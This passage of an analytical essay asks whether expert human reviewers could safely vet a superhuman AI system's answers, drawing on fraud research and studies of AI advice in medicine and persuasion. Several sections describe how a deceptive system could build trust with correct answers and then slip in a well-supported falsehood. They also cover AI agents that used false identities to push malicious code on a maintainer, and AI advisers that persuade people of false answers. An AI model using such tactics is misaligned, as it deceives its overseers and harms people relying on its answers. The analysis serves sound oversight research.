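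For the trainees, half of the advice was wrong, and each wrong estimate was at least 33 percentage points away from the right one. The advanced group noticed the wrong estimates, and their median confidence in them was 1 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 3 for the early group. Dratsch and colleagues instead made the first ten suggestions correct, to establish the system's credibility, and then 12 of the next 40 wrong. The radiologists also had to read images, while the trainees read written descriptions, which may have made wrong estimates easier to spot. Expertise may therefore protect people well against an adviser that is often and plainly wrong, but much less against one with a good record.

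People's confidence does not reliably warn them of bad advice either. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, experienced and inexperienced clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when an AI tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. They felt somewhat more confident with the tool than without it (p = .058), but their confidence was not related to whether the tool was right.

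### Honest mistakes and deception

Advice that is sometimes unintentionally wrong can still be worth following. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built an assistant called CORA, which answers questions about skin disease and shows supporting passages from guidelines and textbooks. Forty-six doctors answered 16 questions each. For each question, they chose an answer, saw CORA's answer and passages, judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

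In 48 decisions the doctor had been right and CORA was wrong, and the doctor kept the right answer in 31 of them. Doctors did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the passages supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the passages at random, so the wrong answers that looked well supported may simply have been the most tempting ones. Still, none of the passages can really have established a wrong answer, so the doctors who saw support in them were taking a text on the right topic for proof.

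Deferring to CORA was still a sensible policy. In another 171 decisions, the doctor had been wrong and CORA was right. When only one of them was right, it was CORA 78% of the time, and 84% of the time if a passage seemed to support CORA's answer. If the doctors had accepted every answer from CORA, they would have been right in 87.5% of all 736 decisions, compared with the 82.6% they achieved by deciding case by case.

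That calculation works because CORA's mistakes were accidental and unrelated to who was reading or what was at stake. To convince a doctor of one particular falsehood, a deceptive system could answer every other question correctly and choose passages that made the false answer look sound. The doctor would have good reason to defer to it, because its record up to that point would be excellent. The mammogram experiment came closest to this, since the researchers built up trust before introducing errors, but the false suggestions there were just categories, with no supporting argument.

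The medical studies therefore measure how well experts catch errors in advice that nobody is defending. They could understate the danger from a deceptive system, which would choose errors that are hard to see and could answer the doctor's doubts. They could also overstate the danger, because people who suspect deception may check more than people who expect honest help. The doctors working with CORA did not know that some of its answers were wrong, and they were told not to look anything up or ask a colleague, although many fraud targets escape by consulting an independent source.

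### AI in scam conversations

A few researchers have tested AI systems in the role of the scammer. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied scams like the one that ruined the banker Shan Hanes. For a week, 22 people exchanged messages with two partners they thought were human, one of which was an AI system. They trusted the AI partner more (p = .007) and complied with its request 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human partner.

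If each partner put the request to all 22 participants, those percentages amount to about ten people and four. The difference is striking, but with so few people another sample could easily produce a narrower one. The experiment is also too small to give useful evidence on whether those who knew more about scams held out better. It adds to the work of Hackenburg and colleagues by suggesting that the AI advantage does not seem to depend on supplying many facts in a short conversation, since trust built over a week presumably rests on something else.

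People can also turn down an AI system that is lying to them. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI agents using false identities had pressed an open-source maintainer (someone who decides which changes go into a piece of public software) to accept malicious code, and that he rejected it.

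## From defrauded experts to experts who read a superhuman system's answers

One could argue from the evidence on fraud that an answering system would not be safe just because forewarned experts decide which of its answers to act on.

1. Ordinary human fraudsters deceive experts, including people who have heard of the fraud.
2. These experts give in because somebody persuades them, not because they are ignorant of the subject.
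3. An answering system more persuasive than any human would be better at this than the fraudsters are.
4. Choosing expert, forewarned readers would therefore not make the system's answers safe to act on.

The wider claim that human judges are a weak point comes from general works on AI, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, he considers confining an AI system and using it as an oracle, but warns that "Human beings are not secure systems". Hackenburg and colleagues mention the narrower worry that AI systems with the wrong objectives could sway the people who audit them.

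The argument holds even if the system does not intend to deceive, as long as some of its wrong answers come with very good reasons. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on how AI produces false positives in science, explains why that might happen. Developers optimize generative models to produce output that a human judge finds plausible. Plausible output is often true, but the training does not guarantee it, so a convincing answer is weaker evidence than it would be if only people who were right could write one. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises a similar concern that fluent, assured language may convey more confidence to doctors than an answer deserves, but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

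### How well the steps hold up

Cases such as the Madoff affair show that experts can fail, but not how often. The failure rate matters more for a gatekeeper checking a system's answers than for a fraudster, who can ring thousands of people and needs only a few to pay. The gatekeeper may have to reject every false answer. Someone who accepted one false answer in 100 would be a far better judge than the people in any of the experiments so far, yet after 100 false answers they would have a 63% chance of having accepted at least one. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm a single wrong answer could do.

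The idea that experts fail because they are persuaded, not because they lack knowledge, fits investment fraud better than lottery scams, whose victims knew less about finance than the general public. It also conflicts with the studies that made everyone the same offer, in which people who knew more complied somewhat less often.

The argument does not need the strong form of this step. If knowledge protects people only partially, which is consistent with the equal-exposure studies, then expert readers would not make the answers safe. Those studies are, however, evidence against the stronger conclusion that experts would judge the answers no better than anyone else.

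The step about superhuman persuasion rests mostly on measurements of volunteers' opinions on policy. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, came closer to measuring deception. Participants in their four experiments answered 30 puzzles that had correct answers, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. They then discussed five of the puzzles with an adviser who had been told to argue for a particular answer. In the experiment that compared AI with human advisers, GPT-5 won people over to a false answer in 63% of the final conversations, compared with 33% for the humans.

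This is good evidence that AI can argue for a false claim more persuasively than an ordinary person can. But the human advisers were other participants, not con artists, and the listeners were not specialists and lost nothing by being wrong.

### Four kinds of protection

People resist fraud by knowing the subject of the offer, knowing how persuasion works, having heard of the particular trick, or checking with someone outside the conversation. Some of these defenses would help much more than others when people read a very persuasive system's answers.

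Knowledge of the subject helps most when the reader can verify the answer. If a system claims to have found two numbers that multiply to give a third, the reader can do the multiplication, and the quality of the accompanying text makes no difference. A puzzle used by Jones and colleagues shows how hard it can be to defend a false answer that the reader can check. A sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and the question is when it was half its ten-day size. The answer is day 9. An AI adviser told to argue for day 5 abandoned that position in 54% of the conversations. Across all the experiments, AI advisers abandoned their position in 8% of conversations in which they had to defend a false answer, and in one of 1,467 in which they had to defend a true one.

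Stronger models may be better at holding a false position. GPT-5 never gave way in 702 conversations, whereas the older GPT-4.5 sometimes did on the same puzzles. (The team had by then dropped the two puzzles on which advisers gave way most often, including the one about sourdough.)

Confidence in a correct answer also gave people some protection. The statistical model of Jones and colleagues predicts that, among people whose first answer was correct, an AI adviser would change the minds of 82% of those who were 50% sure and 60% of those who were 90% sure. These people were not experts. Students in the earlier experiments got 49% of the two-option puzzles right, no better than guessing, so some of those who felt sure may have had little reason to. A specialist who could explain why an answer was right would presumably do better, but it is hard to say by how much.

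Specialists lose much of this advantage when nobody has yet worked out the answer. *UQ* (2025), a collection of unsolved questions for testing AI models, had specialists or the people who posed the questions judge answers that an automated checker had passed. They could verify answers to only 91 of the 144 questions, and most of the models' answers to those were wrong. The models date from 2025, so the error rate is probably out of date, but better models would not make it easier to find people who can judge the answers. A common fault, which the automated checker had missed, was citing references that do not exist. Looking up a reference takes a minute, so an answer that is hard to judge as a whole may still have parts that a reader can easily check.

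According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people become more likely to defer to an AI system as its output gets harder to check. Adding an explanation does not reliably help, and sometimes makes people trust a wrong recommendation more. Expertise would therefore protect readers least when answers are hardest to check, which is also when they would most want a superhuman system.

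Readers who cannot check answers also cannot learn which advisers to distrust. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues had an AI adviser argue against the correct answer that each participant was most sure of. Participants were 95% sure of these answers on average. The adviser had been right in all four earlier conversations with some participants and wrong in all four with others. The researchers told half of the participants the correct answer after each conversation.

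| People who gave up their correct answer | Told the right answer each time | Never told |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser had been right four times | 67% | 38% |
| Adviser had been wrong four times | 21% | 48% |

With about 50 people in each group, the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance, so an adviser's record made no detectable difference to people who never learned the answers. People who did learn the answers soon discounted a bad adviser, but they came to trust a good one so much that two thirds of them dropped an answer they had been nearly certain of. A specialist who had confirmed many of a system's answers might likewise believe it too readily on a question that nobody could confirm.

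Knowledge of persuasion would probably carry over less well. GPT-5 used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% for the human advisers, and someone trained to spot false deadlines would see nothing suspicious in a calculation. When an AI adviser flattered people in its first message, its odds of persuading them were about two and a half times as high, which resembles the "expert snare" that Pratkanis's team proposed. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. Watching for flattery also wouldn't help a reader much, since GPT-5 used it in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same puzzles.

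People were also poor at recognizing deliberate deception. In the first experiment, those who dealt with the consistently wrong adviser knew it was often wrong. But they rated honest error (5.7) almost as likely as deliberate deception (5.9) on a scale of 1 to 7, although the adviser was following instructions to argue for wrong answers.

Someone has to know a trick before they can warn others about it. Police can describe the call from a supposed grandson because thousands of fraudsters have made it, but a new argument may contain a flaw that nobody has seen before. A general warning is always possible but may achieve little. In the first experiment, the instructions told all participants that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically, and the consent form mentioned deception. Because everyone received this warning, the experiment did not measure how much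 it helped, but many people were clearly still easy to persuade. Warnings about a specific payment or diagnosis worked better in the trials on Alipay and with doctors, but a person or another system first has to find a reason to doubt that specific answer.

Checking outside the conversation seems the most likely to carry over. In a study described by Stanford (2017), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched ten university historians, ten professional fact checkers and 25 undergraduates judge information online. In one task, participants compared the website of the American Academy of Pediatrics with that of a much smaller advocacy group with a similar name. The fact checkers easily identified the group's position, but most of the historians thought both sites reliable. The historians tended to stay on a page and judge it by its professional-looking name, logo or scholarly references, while the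 fact checkers soon left it and opened others to find out who was behind it.

The study was small, and the bullying article was outside the historians' subject, although judging sources is a large part of their work. Still, it shows why this kind of protection is different, since a page's persuasiveness matters much less to someone who is reading a different page.

To check a system's answer, readers would need a source that the system had not influenced. If the answer was new, there might be no such source, and somebody would have to run the experiment or redo the derivation, which could take months.

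### A warned reader and a stronger persuader

Some invented numbers show how a warning and a more persuasive system might combine. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. Suppose 16% of lay readers accept a false answer from an ordinary persuader, which gives odds of 16 to 84, or 0.19. If a warning halves the odds, 8.7% of warned readers will accept it. Halving is generous, since the repeated mailings in the postal trial cut the odds of paying a scammer again by only about a quarter. Then suppose a superhuman persuader multiplies everyone's odds by 7.4.

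| Persuader | Odds multiplied by | Lay readers who yield | Warned readers who yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human | 1 | 16% | 8.7% |
| AI, with the advantage measured by Jones and colleagues | 3.2 | 38% | 23% |
| Superhuman system (assumed) | 7.4 | 58% | 41% |

The middle row uses the AI advisers' measured advantage over other participants. The 7.4 is only an assumption about a system that does not yet exist. The warning is still worth giving in the bottom row, where it keeps 17 readers in every 100 from yielding, compared with about 7 in the top row. But a warned reader facing the superhuman system is more than twice as likely to yield as an unwarned reader facing an ordinary persuader.

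These figures assume that a stronger persuader multiplies the odds equally for warned and unwarned readers, but no direct evidence supports this. The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues gives a reason to doubt it. Having been right in earlier conversations multiplied an AI adviser's odds of success by about eight, but a human adviser's by only about 1.3, an increase that could be due to chance. The effect of a warning might also depend on the persuader.

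If the system could explain the warning away, as some fraudsters do, warned readers would be no better off than unwarned ones, and 58% of them would accept the false answer. But the warning might also protect some readers much more than others. Suppose nine in ten warned readers always check an outside source and so never accept the false answer, while the tenth accepts it 87% of the time. The group average is still 8.7%. Multiplying the tenth reader's odds by 7.4 raises that person's chance of accepting the answer from 87% to 98%, but raises the group average only to 9.8%.

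An experiment with ordinary persuaders would record the same 8.7% whether the group would hold out against a much stronger persuader or 41% of it would yield. To tell these two groups apart, researchers would have to look at why people refused. Someone who refuses because the argument seemed weak may accept a better one, but someone who refuses until a colleague has repeated the calculation probably will not.

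### Reviewers who are not alone

Critics can reasonably object that fraud victims are a bad model for professional reviewers. Fraudsters hurry their targets and tell them to keep quiet, whereas a trained reviewer would have days to think, colleagues to ask and a duty to doubt. Reviewers could also withhold approval, as the advisers who avoided Madoff did, even if they had not detected a falsehood.

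An institution could add safeguards that fraud victims don't have. It could ask several people to judge each answer separately. If three warned readers each had a 41% chance of accepting a false answer, and any one of them could block it, the answer would get through only 7% of the time. The institution could also mix in questions whose answers it already knew, to give reviewers the feedback that helped people discount a bad adviser.

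Some evidence from medical practice suggests that professionals keep their own judgement. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial that compared doctors' clinical notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A statistical classifier did barely better than chance at telling the two sets apart (p = .81), and the researchers found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. They took this as evidence that the doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's assessments.

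That trial is reassuring about doctors' everyday use of a chatbot but is weak evidence about how they handle wrong answers. Nobody had designed the chatbot to mislead, and if it mostly agreed with the doctors, their notes would have looked much the same whether or not they deferred to it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers planted errors in the model's advice. Doctors who received that advice chose the right leading diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for those given sound advice. They could also use conventional diagnostic resources and had an average of more than 12 minutes per case. The SEC's examiners had far more time, as well as colleagues and a legal duty to doubt, and still accepted Madoff's explanations.

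Starting out sceptical may not be enough either. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of listeners who had at first opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. The listeners were volunteers with no professional reason to resist persuasion, so reviewers would probably be harder to persuade. But the result suggests that initial disagreement protects people less against AI than against human persuaders.

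The 7% figure for three reviewers assumes that they make their mistakes independently. If all three read the same answer, an argument that persuades one will often persuade the others. If they always reacted alike, the panel would let through 41% of false answers, the same as a single reviewer. Colleagues add most when they work on the question without seeing the system's reasoning, but this takes much longer than reading it.

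Test questions have a similar limitation. They measure how reliable the system is on questions that people can mark, so a good score is useful but only indirect evidence of its reliability on questions that nobody can mark.

Withholding approval also means losing correct answers, and more of them as the system improves. The dermatology assistant CORA was right far more often than the doctors who disagreed with it, so a reviewer who kept overruling a system like that would usually be wrong. A panel that approved only answers outsiders had confirmed would be much harder to fool, but mainly because of the confirmation, not the panel's expertise. It would also have to reject many of the answers that made the system worth consulting.
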